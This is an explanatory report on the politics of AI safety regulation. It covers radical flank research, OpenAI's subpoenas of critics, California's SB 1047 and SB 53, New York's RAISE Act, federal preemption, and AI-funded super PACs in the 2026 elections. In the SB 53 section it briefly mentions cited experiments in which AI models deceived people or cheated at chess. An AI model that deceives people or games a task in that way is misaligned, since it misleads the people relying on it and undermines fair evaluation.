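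Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, avoided this problem with two online experiments on 2,772 people, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants first read about an activist group, and the researchers varied its demand and tactics separately. In the climate experiment, the group wanted either to end fossil fuel use within a year or to phase it out in cars and buildings over 15 years. Its members either marched peacefully or damaged property and threw stones at employees' cars. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group.

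| What the first group was like | Support for the moderate group: animal rights | Support for the moderate group: climate |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate demand, moderate tactics | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Moderate demand, radical tactics | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical demand, moderate tactics | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Radical demand, radical tactics | 5.17 | 72.8 |

The two experiments used different scales, but in each, radical tactics raised support for the moderate group slightly, by about a seventh of a standard deviation. The first group's demand had no statistically significant effect on that support in either experiment. PauseAI combines a drastic demand with lawful tactics, so the third row of the table is the closest match. The results in that row give little reason to think that asking for a halt either helps or harms groups such as Americans for Responsible Innovation.

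A radical group can itself lose support. In the animal rights experiment, a radical demand cut support for the group that made it from 4.46 to 2.53, about twice the loss from radical tactics. PauseAI US might avoid this if most Americans already like the idea of a pause, as its organising director, Felix de Simone, told Transformer. The public would then hardly see it as a radical flank, even if a senator's staff did.

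The design also favoured the moderates, as Simpson and colleagues acknowledge. Participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which sharpens the contrast, and nobody told them that the groups were really the same, a claim that opponents of AI regulation would have good reason to make.

Other studies mostly find some benefit to moderates, with complications:

- *The Radical Flank* reports two experiments in which participants read a fake news article about a peaceful, violent or mixed movement. A radical flank increased support for the moderates in one, and in the other it reduced support for the radicals. Faunalytics' *The Influence Of Radical Flanks On Social Movement Support* describes what appears to be the first of these, with 485 British participants.
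- Researchers surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil blocked a London motorway in 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. But those who had identified little with moderate groups tended to turn against climate policy.
- *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* analysed 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 readers' comments. More coverage of a radical group went with more support for a moderate one in news articles and in comments at left-leaning outlets, and with less in comments at right-leaning ones. Neither pattern lasted.
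- *They’re going too far*, an Austrian experiment with 1,407 people, found that moderates gained support by actively distancing themselves from radicals.

Extreme protest may also affect a group and its cause differently. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Activists dilemma* describes experiments in which people turned against protesters who used extreme tactics, even those on their own side. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports research in which such protests reduced support for the group but made people more concerned about climate change.

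None of these studies was about AI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* was, but it compared messages, not groups. Social Change Lab's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a proposal for experiments on about 1,600 people in Britain and the United States, also covers messages. The results from climate and animal rights may not apply to AI, since most people have held views on those subjects for years and may not know of any moderate AI safety group. All this research also measures public opinion, while Leicht's worry is partly about legislators, who can refuse a meeting whatever the public thinks.

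### The OpenAI subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI was fighting a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, its co-founder turned competitor, and planning to restructure its business. It used the lawsuit to demand documents from its critics. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) counted at least seven nonprofits that OpenAI had subpoenaed.

Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, received two subpoenas from OpenAI in August, one for Encode and one for himself, as Krietzberg (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield*. A sheriff's deputy delivered them to his home. Calvin said OpenAI wanted his communications with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees about SB 53, the state's AI transparency law, which Encode had helped to draft. He accused the company of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics. Johnston received a nearly identical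 demand for The Midas Project's communications with journalists, lawmakers and other groups. He suspected that OpenAI wanted to overwhelm his organisation with paperwork just before officials in two states decided whether to approve the restructuring.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied this. He said Encode had taken Musk's side in the case, that OpenAI wanted to know about conflicts of interest and ties to competitors, and that sheriffs routinely deliver subpoenas. He also said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only submitted comments on how to align it with other standards (The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*). Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, complained that the groups kept avoiding the question of "who is really funding them" (The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*).

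OpenAI had some grounds for asking Encode about Musk, because Encode had filed a court brief supporting some of his arguments. That does not explain why OpenAI needed Calvin's discussions of a state bill. The link to Musk seems even weaker for The Midas Project, which had criticised the restructuring in an open letter. Even Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great", though he agreed that Musk was out to get the company.

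The subpoenas revealed little about who pays for these groups. According to thezvi's *OpenAI #15*, Calvin said that Musk did not fund Encode and that the documents OpenAI requested about Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, did not exist. Johnston said that The Midas Project had never taken money from Musk, and that he would have told OpenAI so if it had asked. He also said that insurers had refused to cover his organisation because of news about the subpoena, according to *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 billion OpenAI Foundation has other nonprofits on edge* found that nonprofit leaders were still worried about the subpoenas months after the restructuring.

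Either group could have answered O'Leary's question without a subpoena by publishing a full list of its donors. But that would also have given OpenAI the names of everyone who paid for criticism of it, and some donors might have stopped giving.

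## How the roles combined on AI bills

SB 53, the California law at issue in Encode's subpoena, was State Senator Scott Wiener's second attempt to regulate the companies that build the most advanced AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. Legislative committee staff analysed both bills several times and listed the groups for and against them, so outsiders can follow what lobbyists, scientists and companies did more closely than on most federal bills.

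### Who was behind SB 1047

In California, a bill's "author" is the legislator who introduces it, and its "sponsors" are outside groups that develop or request it and then campaign for it. SB 1047's three sponsors were Encode (then called Encode Justice), the CAIS Action Fund, and Economic Security California Action. The last of these came from outside the AI safety network. In a statement released by Senator Scott Wiener's office, its director, Teri Olle, presented the bill mainly as a way to hold Big Tech accountable.

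An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) describes the bill as it stood that June. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. Before training one, a developer would have to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down. Developers could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. A new state body, the Frontier Model Division, would oversee developers. Fines could reach 10% of the cost of developing the model, or 30% for a repeat violation.

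Sponsors usually help draft bills, but the analysis does not attribute particular clauses to them. It comes closest in a passage about a broadly worded exemption. Staff worried that the wording might exempt the maker of a robot that stabbed people, since someone could do the same with an ordinary knife. Wiener and the sponsors explained what they had meant the exemption to cover, so the sponsors evidently knew the text well.

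Senator Scott Wiener's office publicised the views of Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most prominent AI researchers, as scientific support. The committee's analysis opened with a letter in which current and former OpenAI employees warned of risks as severe as human extinction. The committee's staff therefore took the safety groups' main concern seriously, though in this case they quoted people from the industry.

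The committee did not discuss who funded the sponsors. Two of them, the CAIS Action Fund and Encode, had donors who worried about catastrophe (see the previous section), but that does not show that any donor asked for this bill. Private foundations had good reason not to ask, because they are taxed on grants earmarked for lobbying.

The committee listed 39 supporters, including the sponsors. Many were safety research groups, student groups or AI start-ups, and they were less independent of one another than their number suggests. FAR.AI and Redwood Research, for example, have both received money from Coefficient Giving. Twenty-one business groups opposed the bill. Some, such as the Flasher Barricade Association, had no obvious stake in advanced AI, so the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), which wrote for a coalition of trade associations, may have recruited allies too.

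### What changed in 2024

The committee's June amendments mostly made the bill stricter, partly because CalChamber had found a flaw in it. A developer could avoid most of the bill's duties by showing that its model would have no dangerous abilities, but it had to do so before training the model, when there was nothing to test. CalChamber wanted a lighter bill, but the committee removed the exemption, so every covered developer would have to assess its models. The committee also required outside audits from 2028. It moved towards the critics on shutdowns, clarifying that developers need only be able to shut down copies they control. That mattered to open-source developers, who publish models for anyone to download.

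Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* argued that the bill discriminated against start-ups because it treated new models more strictly than models built on large companies' models. The committee thought such fears were exaggerated, since few start-ups spend $100 million training a model.

Anthropic has the best-documented claim to have changed the text of SB 1047. In July 2024 it wrote to the legislature, offering to support the bill if Wiener amended it. It wanted the state to deter companies from causing harm rather than prescribe precautions and enforce them before any harm occurred. On August 15 Wiener dropped the Frontier Model Division, removed a perjury penalty and changed the legal standard for developers, as the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported. He also limited fines to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk, according to *SB 1047 August 15 Author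 Amendments Overview*, from a website campaigning for the bill.

In a second letter, Anthropic (2024) wrote that the bill could now do a good deal to prevent serious risks, but complained that the audit rules and a state agency's powers still allowed some enforcement before harm occurred. Anthropic had asked in writing for specific changes and got several of them within weeks, which is stronger evidence of influence than a resemblance between a law and a think tank's report. Still, Wiener might have made some of these changes without Anthropic, because CalChamber had also objected to criminal liability and some people thought the amendments would help the bill pass the Assembly.

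The changes did not satisfy the bill's critics in Congress. In an August 19 letter, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the improvements but still found "substantial problems" with the way the bill worked. They had already taken their concerns to Newsom. The Assembly passed the bill 49 to 15 and the Senate 29 to 9, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office.

### The veto and the governor's experts

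In vetoing SB 1047, Newsom objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, although smaller models might prove just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting. CalChamber had made a very similar complaint about high-risk uses, which makes it a plausible influence on the veto. But Newsom had many advisers and could have reached the same view through any of them.

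His complaint about size can't have been decisive. SB 53, which he later signed, also applies only to models trained with a very large amount of computing power, and puts most of its duties on companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. He probably cared more about what the bill made companies do.

After the veto, Newsom asked a working group to propose a better approach. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Li had argued publicly against SB 1047, but the group's June 2025 report supported public disclosure of safety practices, reporting of serious incidents, whistleblower protections and independent evaluation.

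Few of these ideas were new to Wiener, since SB 1047 had contained versions of all four. But the working group recommended them under the governor's authority, which made it harder for him to veto a bill based on them. It also favoured disclosure over detailed technical rules. The working group would probably not have existed without SB 1047, so the safety groups that sponsored the failed bill helped bring about the next one, though they had no control over what the experts wrote.

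### SB 53 expands and contracts

SB 53 began as a small bill to protect whistleblowers and set up planning for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers. The California Senate Judiciary Committee received no opposition by its deadline, and the Senate passed the bill 37–0 in May 2025.

In July, soon after the working group reported, Senator Scott Wiener added disclosure rules for developers to the bill. Encode AI (2025) said in a press release that his amendments would turn the group's recommendations into law, and Wiener's office made the same connection. Encode, which had helped draft the bill, was again a sponsor, as was Economic Security California Action. The Secure AI Project had replaced the CAIS Action Fund, which is not listed among the bill's supporters either. But Nathan Calvin, the fund's senior policy counsel during the fight over SB 1047, was still involved, by then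 as Encode's general counsel.

Under the expanded bill, a large developer must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a model. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state. The state does not decide whether the plan is good enough.

An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) shows how researchers contributed. It cites the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction and a textbook by the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks. It also cites AI 2027, a forecast led by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which registered its support for the bill. The analysis relies heavily on the governor's working group and cites experiments in which AI models deceived people or cheated at chess.

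In September, Wiener narrowed the bill again. The committee said this was "to address opposition concerns", but did not identify who had asked for each change. Encode told CalMatters that the governor's office had helped shape the final amendments (*Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*). If so, Newsom's staff were negotiating the text before it reached his desk, and industry groups may have won some of their concessions through him.

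The next table lists the main changes to both bills and who is known to have wanted them.

| Provision | Change | Who is on record as objecting |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047: exemption for models judged safe in advance | Abolished, June 2024 | CalChamber called it unworkable |
| SB 1047: duty to be able to shut models down | Limited to copies the developer controls, June 2024 | CalChamber and open-source developers |
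| SB 1047: Frontier Model Division | Dropped, August 2024 | Anthropic opposed its power to issue prescriptive guidance |
| SB 1047: fines before any harm | Limited to harm or imminent risk, August 2024 | Anthropic |
| SB 1047: perjury penalty | Removed, August 2024 | CalChamber opposed criminal liability |
| SB 53: independent audits from 2030 | Dropped, September 2025 | "Opposition", with no group named |
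| SB 53: maximum fine of $10 million | Cut to $1 million, September 2025 | "Opposition"; CalChamber still thought $1 million excessive |
| SB 53: whistleblower protection for contractors | Removed, September 2025 | "Opposition"; CalChamber opposed special rules for one industry |
| SB 53: publication of risk assessments for models used internally | Replaced by confidential summaries to the state, September 2025 | "Opposition"; CalChamber feared leaks |

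Two of the September changes went against the working group's advice. The group had stressed independent evaluation, but one change removed the audits. It had also warned against deciding whom to regulate by company size, but Wiener raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Both sides cited the group selectively, and CalChamber then quoted its warning about company size to argue that the bill overlooked small developers of dangerous models.

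Anthropic endorsed SB 53 that month, the first large AI company to do so, according to KQED. In its letter to the committee, Anthropic welcomed the bill's use of disclosure in place of the technical mandates of SB 1047, and pointed out that the bill would require companies to do what Anthropic and several competitors already did. The law would therefore cost Anthropic little and stop competitors from saving money by dropping their own safety practices. Anthropic thus had a commercial reason to support the bill, though it may also have wanted the safety benefits.

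The Assembly passed SB 53 by 45 votes to 7 (California Legislature, 2025), and the Senate approved the amended version by 29 to 8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). Newsom signed it on September 29.

The safety groups won a law, SB 53, but it is much weaker than SB 1047, the bill they had sought in 2024. Under SB 1047, a repeat violation involving a model that cost $100 million could have brought a $30 million fine. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation and does not forbid the release of a dangerous model. The sponsors also welcomed the law for different reasons. Economic Security Project (2025), whose affiliate sponsored both bills, put CalCompute ahead of the safety rules when it announced the signing.

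### A broader coalition in California

The committee's lists show how much the coalition changed between the two bills. The figures below include the sponsors and count Encode once, although it appears on the 2025 list under three names.

| | SB 1047, June 2024 | SB 53, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 39 | 54 |
| Unions among them | 1 | 3 |
| Groups for children, parents or young people, apart from Encode | 0 | About 12 |
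| Leading AI developers among them | 0 | 1 (Anthropic) |
| Opposed, or opposed unless amended | 21 | 9 |

The first list dates from more than two months before SB 1047's final vote, so it misses later supporters, and the second still includes the Center for AI Policy, which closed in 2025. A name on either list can mean anything from months of lobbying to one email.

Unions and child-safety groups gave Wiener a good answer to the charge that only people worried about science fiction wanted the bill. But they don't seem to have changed many votes in the Senate, which approved the final version of SB 1047 by 29 to 9 and that of SB 53 by 29 to 8. The legislature had been willing to pass SB 1047, the stronger bill, and the obstacle was Governor Newsom. The new allies may have helped persuade him to sign SB 53 in September 2025, but that bill was also weaker, had fewer opponents and an endorsement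 from Anthropic, and followed a report he had commissioned himself. Any of these could explain why he signed, though the most likely reason seems to be that the bill was weaker.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a similar bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. An industry-funded election campaign later targeted Alex Bores, the bill's author in the Assembly, as the next section describes. While the bill awaited Governor Kathy Hochul's decision, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection compared it with SB 53. The New York bill would have given developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, against 15 days in California, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

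Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes to it. She kept the 72-hour deadline but cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, a tenth of what legislators had approved. The signed version closely follows California's SB 53 but adds an office in New York's financial regulator to oversee developers. In both states, the governor accepted disclosure and incident reporting requirements after legislators had backed tougher rules. The differences between the bill's two versions don't show who persuaded Hochul to cut the fines.

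### The federal fight over preemption

Companies that dislike state AI laws can ask Congress to override them all at once. In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into their main budget bill. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts.

The moratorium came closer to passing than that vote suggests. Two days earlier, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had agreed to a five-year version with Ted Cruz, its main Senate backer. She backed out the next day, saying it would not protect children, artists and conservatives from technology companies, and led the effort to strike it. Once the deal collapsed, other senators had little reason to vote for a clause that was going to lose, so some of the 99 who voted to strike it may not have opposed preemption.

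Forty attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors also wrote to Congress against the moratorium. AI safety groups lobbied against it too, but Blackburn's reasons were different from theirs. The safety groups' outside allies were probably decisive in this case. Blackburn is a conservative senator from Tennessee, which had passed a law to protect musicians from AI imitations. Safety groups had few ways to influence her, while a Republican governor or a parents' group had several.

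The White House then tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. President Trump's Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025, set up a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court. It also denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" laws. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would override some state laws.

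Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, objects to each step, arguing that neither a president nor an agency has the power to cancel state laws this way. Its case is strongest against the executive order, because an order to sue a state does not make the state's law invalid. But lawsuits can have an effect before a judge rules. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, while Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department were challenging the original in court. The timing suggests the suits added pressure, though local businesses may have mattered more.

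Other states kept passing AI laws. Connecticut's governor signed a broad one in 2026 despite a veto request from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that had also opposed both California bills. CCIA's economist estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. He expects about $561 billion of that to come from extra tax revenue as AI is adopted faster, so the estimate largely depends on his assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption.

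### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, offered a compromise draft that would write existing federal AI programmes into law and override some state laws for three years (Kelley 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). One safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

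They introduced the bill in July as the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. States could keep their protections for children, rules for businesses that use AI, and laws that apply to everyone.

That division could split the coalition that defeated the moratorium. A child-safety group could accept the FRONTIER Act without losing the laws it cares about most, while the safety groups would no longer be able to seek stronger rules in the states. The position of Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, shows how this might happen. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he opposes broad preemption and considers three years "a lifetime in AI". Yet he would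 leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and keep children's safety, deepfakes and fraud for the states. Fiefia has also proposed a Utah bill much like SB 53, which suggests he cares about catastrophic risk, but a compromise on his terms could still weaken the states' role in regulating it.

The November 2026 elections changed the bargaining. Democrats won the House by at least 259 seats to 173 and the Senate by 56 to 44, and will take control in January. On November 19 Trahan outlined a new version of the FRONTIER Act with "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override weaker state laws and leave stronger ones in place. It would also add audits and make companies disclose when AI systems help build their successors. Lau and colleagues noted that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

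EPIC's director has asked for something close to a floor, and safety groups have good reason to like it. But the timing suggests the election was the main cause of Trahan's rewrite, since she no longer needs Republican votes to pass a bill in the House. In the Senate, Democrats will still be four votes short of the 60 they usually need to end debate, and Trump can veto whatever passes. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports bipartisan interest in rules for advanced models but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain under divided government.

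Trahan has not published the full text, and her outline may not settle how to decide whether a state law is stronger than the federal floor. California, for instance, gives developers longer to report incidents than New York does, but it also requires a public report for each new model. A court deciding whether California's SB 53 is "more protective" than a federal law might have to compare the two clause by clause.

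If Congress passes a floor, the safety groups may have more allies than in 2024. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write AI bills but is too new to have influenced any.

### Who acted at each stage

The table combines the California, New York and federal fights. It includes almost no funders. Apart from the Future of Life Institute, which registered support for SB 53, funders seem to have left the public work to the groups they pay.

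| Stage | Who is documented as acting | What is missing from the public record |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Legislators introduced the bills. In California, advocacy groups sponsored them. | Who first suggested each bill, and whether a funder encouraged it |
| Drafting | Encode helped to draft SB 53. Sponsors of SB 1047 explained a clause to committee staff. Newsom's working group, led by two academics and a think tank president, provided recommendations. | Dated drafts that would link particular clauses to particular groups |
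| Coalition | Safety groups, unions, child-safety groups and Anthropic backed SB 53, and trade associations opposed it. Governors and attorneys general opposed the federal moratorium. | Who recruited whom, how much work each group did, and who paid for it |
| Amendment | Committee staff tightened SB 1047. Anthropic asked in writing for changes to it and got several. The governor's office helped to shape SB 53, according to Encode. | Who asked for the end of SB 53's audits, and for lower fines in New York |
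| Decision | Newsom vetoed one bill and signed the other, and Hochul signed after negotiating. Blackburn abandoned the compromise on the moratorium. | What lobbyists, donors and companies told them in private |

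## Money in the 2026 elections

When Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly, ran for Congress, two networks of political committees spent more than $20 million for and against him. Leading the Future, whose donors prefer one light federal standard to a range of state AI laws, opposed him, while Public First, which wants stricter rules, supported him. Both also backed Democrats and Republicans in other congressional races, and a smaller group, Guardrails Alliance, joined the side favoring regulation.

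### How the networks are built

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 and copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. In 2024 Fairshake and its affiliates put $133 million into congressional races and backed the winner in 52 of the 61 where they spent at least $100,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*. Fairshake and its affiliates rarely mentioned cryptocurrency in their advertisements. One of Leading the Future's two chief strategists, Josh Vlasto, also does communications work for Fairshake.

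Leading the Future has an affiliated super PAC for each party, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans, and it funds a 501(c)(4), Build American AI. Leading the Future's largest donors are the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $50 million together with their firm, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave $25 million with his wife, Anna. These figures come from Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026).

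Public First began a few months later as a response. Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded it (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). Its 501(c)(4), Public First Action, funds its super PACs, whereas at Leading the Future a super PAC funds the 501(c)(4). This difference largely determines which donors' names the public can see.

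Guardrails Alliance draws its support from technology workers. Its super PAC and 501(c)(4) had together raised $11.7 million by mid-October, according to *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026).

| Network | Super PACs | 501(c)(4) | Some named donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Leading the Future; Think Big (Democrats); American Mission (Republicans) | Build American AI | Andreessen, Horowitz and their firm; the Brockmans; investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway |
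| Public First | Public First (both parties); Jobs and Democracy (Democrats); Defending Our Values (Republicans) | Public First Action | Anthropic, to the 501(c)(4); Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; AI researchers Michael Cohen and Jan Leike |
| Guardrails Alliance | Guardrails Alliance | An affiliated group | Technology workers, as a group |

### Where the names disappear

Early in 2026, before the New York primary, Transformer calculated that Public First Action had sent at least $5.5 million in secret money to Public First's super PACs. Public First Action's only publicly known donor was Anthropic, which had given $20 million on the condition that none of it be used to "influence federal elections". The $5.5 million must therefore have come from other donors, whom Public First Action declined to name. Six individuals had given to the super PACs directly and so appeared in the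 filings. The largest of these gifts was $500,000 from Cohen, who told Transformer he wanted to counteract the AI industry's political spending.

The amount from hidden donors is probably much larger by now. After the primary, Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reported that Public First Action had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. That leaves about $40 million from other donors.

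Anthropic's condition keeps its own money out of congressional campaigns, but it has two limits. If Anthropic pays for Public First Action's staff, polling and issue advertising, other donors' money can go to the super PACs. The condition, as Transformer quotes it, also covers only federal elections. On the day Anthropic announced its first gift, Public First Action launched advertisements supporting Senator Marsha Blackburn, who was running for governor of Tennessee, while Defending Our Values became involved in Pete Ricketts's Senate race in Nebraska (Birnbaum, in *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety*). Using separate groups for the state and federal races fits the condition, though no published source shows which donor paid for the Blackburn advertisements.

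Leading the Future discloses the donors to its super PACs, but not those to Build American AI. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that Build American AI's executive director, Nathan Leamer, told the publication in May 2026 that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". Leading the Future's spokesman replied that no part of the network had ever received money from OpenAI, and OpenAI said that neither it nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI. Leamer may have been thinking of Brockman's gift to Leading the Future as OpenAI's, but outsiders have no way to check who funded Build American AI.

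The network also obscures where its money goes. A July filing by American Mission (2026) lists a payment of $48,951.63 to Summit Ridge Media Group for text messages in a Wyoming race. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), The Intercept found that American Mission had paid Summit Ridge, a new company, $17.4 million for everything from advertising to consulting, and that the network had put more than $30 million through such companies. The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, filed a complaint in May. Its *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) argues that these are shell companies that hide which consultants and advertisers do the work. Leading the Future says its tactics are legal, and the FEC has too few commissioners to rule on the complaint.

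Voters can learn a good deal about who funds Leading the Future but little about whom it pays. They don't learn who many of Public First's donors are.

### The New York primary

In October 2025, Bores entered the race for an open Manhattan seat so safely Democratic that the June primary would probably decide who held it. He was far from the frontrunner when Leading the Future made him its first target that November, and Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, judged that the attack had boosted his campaign.

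In an early advertisement, Think Big warned that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules. It then switched to immigration enforcement, a subject more likely to upset Manhattan Democrats. Mailings accused Bores of hypocrisy about Immigration and Customs Enforcement because he had once worked for Palantir, a data company with contracts at the agency. Bores answered that he had left Palantir because of its work for the agency. He also pointed out that Lonsdale, one of Leading the Future's donors, had co-founded the company.

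Leading the Future supported the final version of New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul had weakened, but still opposed Bores, largely because he had pushed for the stronger version, according to an article republished by the Office of Rep. Lieu. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the trade group Chamber of Progress, described such spending as partly a signal to other politicians that the industry will target anyone who leads a push for regulation without it.

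Public First sent the opposite signal, that it would protect politicians who took the lead. It spent about $15 million supporting Bores, and Leading the Future spent about $8 million opposing him, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, put the support at $19 million because she counted all the pro-safety committees. One of these, Dream NYC, raised only $50,000 in 2025, all from an Anthropic researcher. Transformer reported that Dream NYC's ties to Bores's campaign were close enough for a watchdog to raise concerns about illegal coordination. Anthropic employees also gave $168,500 directly to Bores.

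Rogelberg's title overstates the companies' role. OpenAI says it gave nothing to Leading the Future, and the money came from OpenAI's president and investors. If Public First Action kept to the terms of Anthropic's gift, it could not legally have spent that money on advertisements about Bores.

On June 23 Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, who won with 39% of the vote. No AI company had spent heavily on Lasher, but he was the favourite and had $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. He said in his victory speech that he wouldn't take his cues from either of the "two big AI companies", and he promised to pursue much the same AI rules as Bores.

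It's hard to tell how the AI money affected the vote without polls that track voters before and after they saw the advertisements. WUWM's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), written just before the primary, found that the advertising seemed mainly to have made Bores better known. His supporters outspent Leading the Future by roughly two to one, and he still lost to the candidate most people expected to win. But he had started well behind and finished ahead of Jack Schlossberg, a member of the Kennedy family, so the $15 million may have had some effect.

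If Leading the Future wanted a member for that seat who would leave AI companies alone, it did not get one. Its $8 million could still have been worthwhile if the spending frightened legislators elsewhere.

### The reaction

Some of the strongest reaction came from inside OpenAI. In May, before the primary, employees pressed its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, who had advised on setting up Leading the Future, to explain the company's relationship with the group. On June 1 OpenAI said publicly that no outside political group spoke for it. The pressure grew after the primary, and in September the New York Times reported that the Brockmans had backed out of a second gift of $25 million. Brockman said the super PAC had become a "distraction" at OpenAI, according to Marketplace's *AI spending takes center stage ahead of midterms* (2026).

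Conway, the network's only named donor known to be a Democrat, said through a spokesperson in mid-October that he would not give again. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Brockman's withdrawn gift alone equaled nearly half of the $54 million that Leading the Future eventually spent, so the campaign against Bores may have cost the group far more than $8 million.

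Leading the Future's early fundraising and campaigning also brought in money for its opponents. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund and is active in New York's effective altruism community, told Curi that this was why he began giving to candidates. He didn't want one rich group to scare politicians into silence, as he thought the cryptocurrency industry had in 2024.

In October, Guardrails Alliance announced $1.2 million of advertising against three candidates whom Leading the Future had supported: two Republicans, Aaron Flint in Montana and Jay Feely in Arizona, and a Democrat, Representative Jimmy Gomez of California (Curi (2026), in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*). Some Democrats complained that attacking members of their own party could help elect Republicans who were less inclined to regulate AI. That risk was small in Gomez's district,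 where his opponent was a democratic socialist.

### What happened in November

Public First backed 17 congressional candidates, of whom ten (59%) won. Leading the Future backed 48, of whom 41 had won when Bloomberg reported the results. Two of its races, including the Mississippi Senate race, were still uncalled at that point, so its final win rate is between 85% and 90%.

The candidates who won with Public First's support included Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who each wrote a state AI law. Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Rutinel unseated Gabe Evans, a Republican whom the network had spent about $600,000 opposing.

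Leading the Future's biggest bet in the general election was Senator Darline Graham, a Republican in South Carolina, which Donald Trump had won by 18 points. American Mission and Building the Future, a new super PAC closely linked to the network, spent $4.8 million on her. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Flint and Gomez also lost, as did Laurie Buckhout, a North Carolina Republican whose primary campaign had received about $500,000 from Leading the Future.

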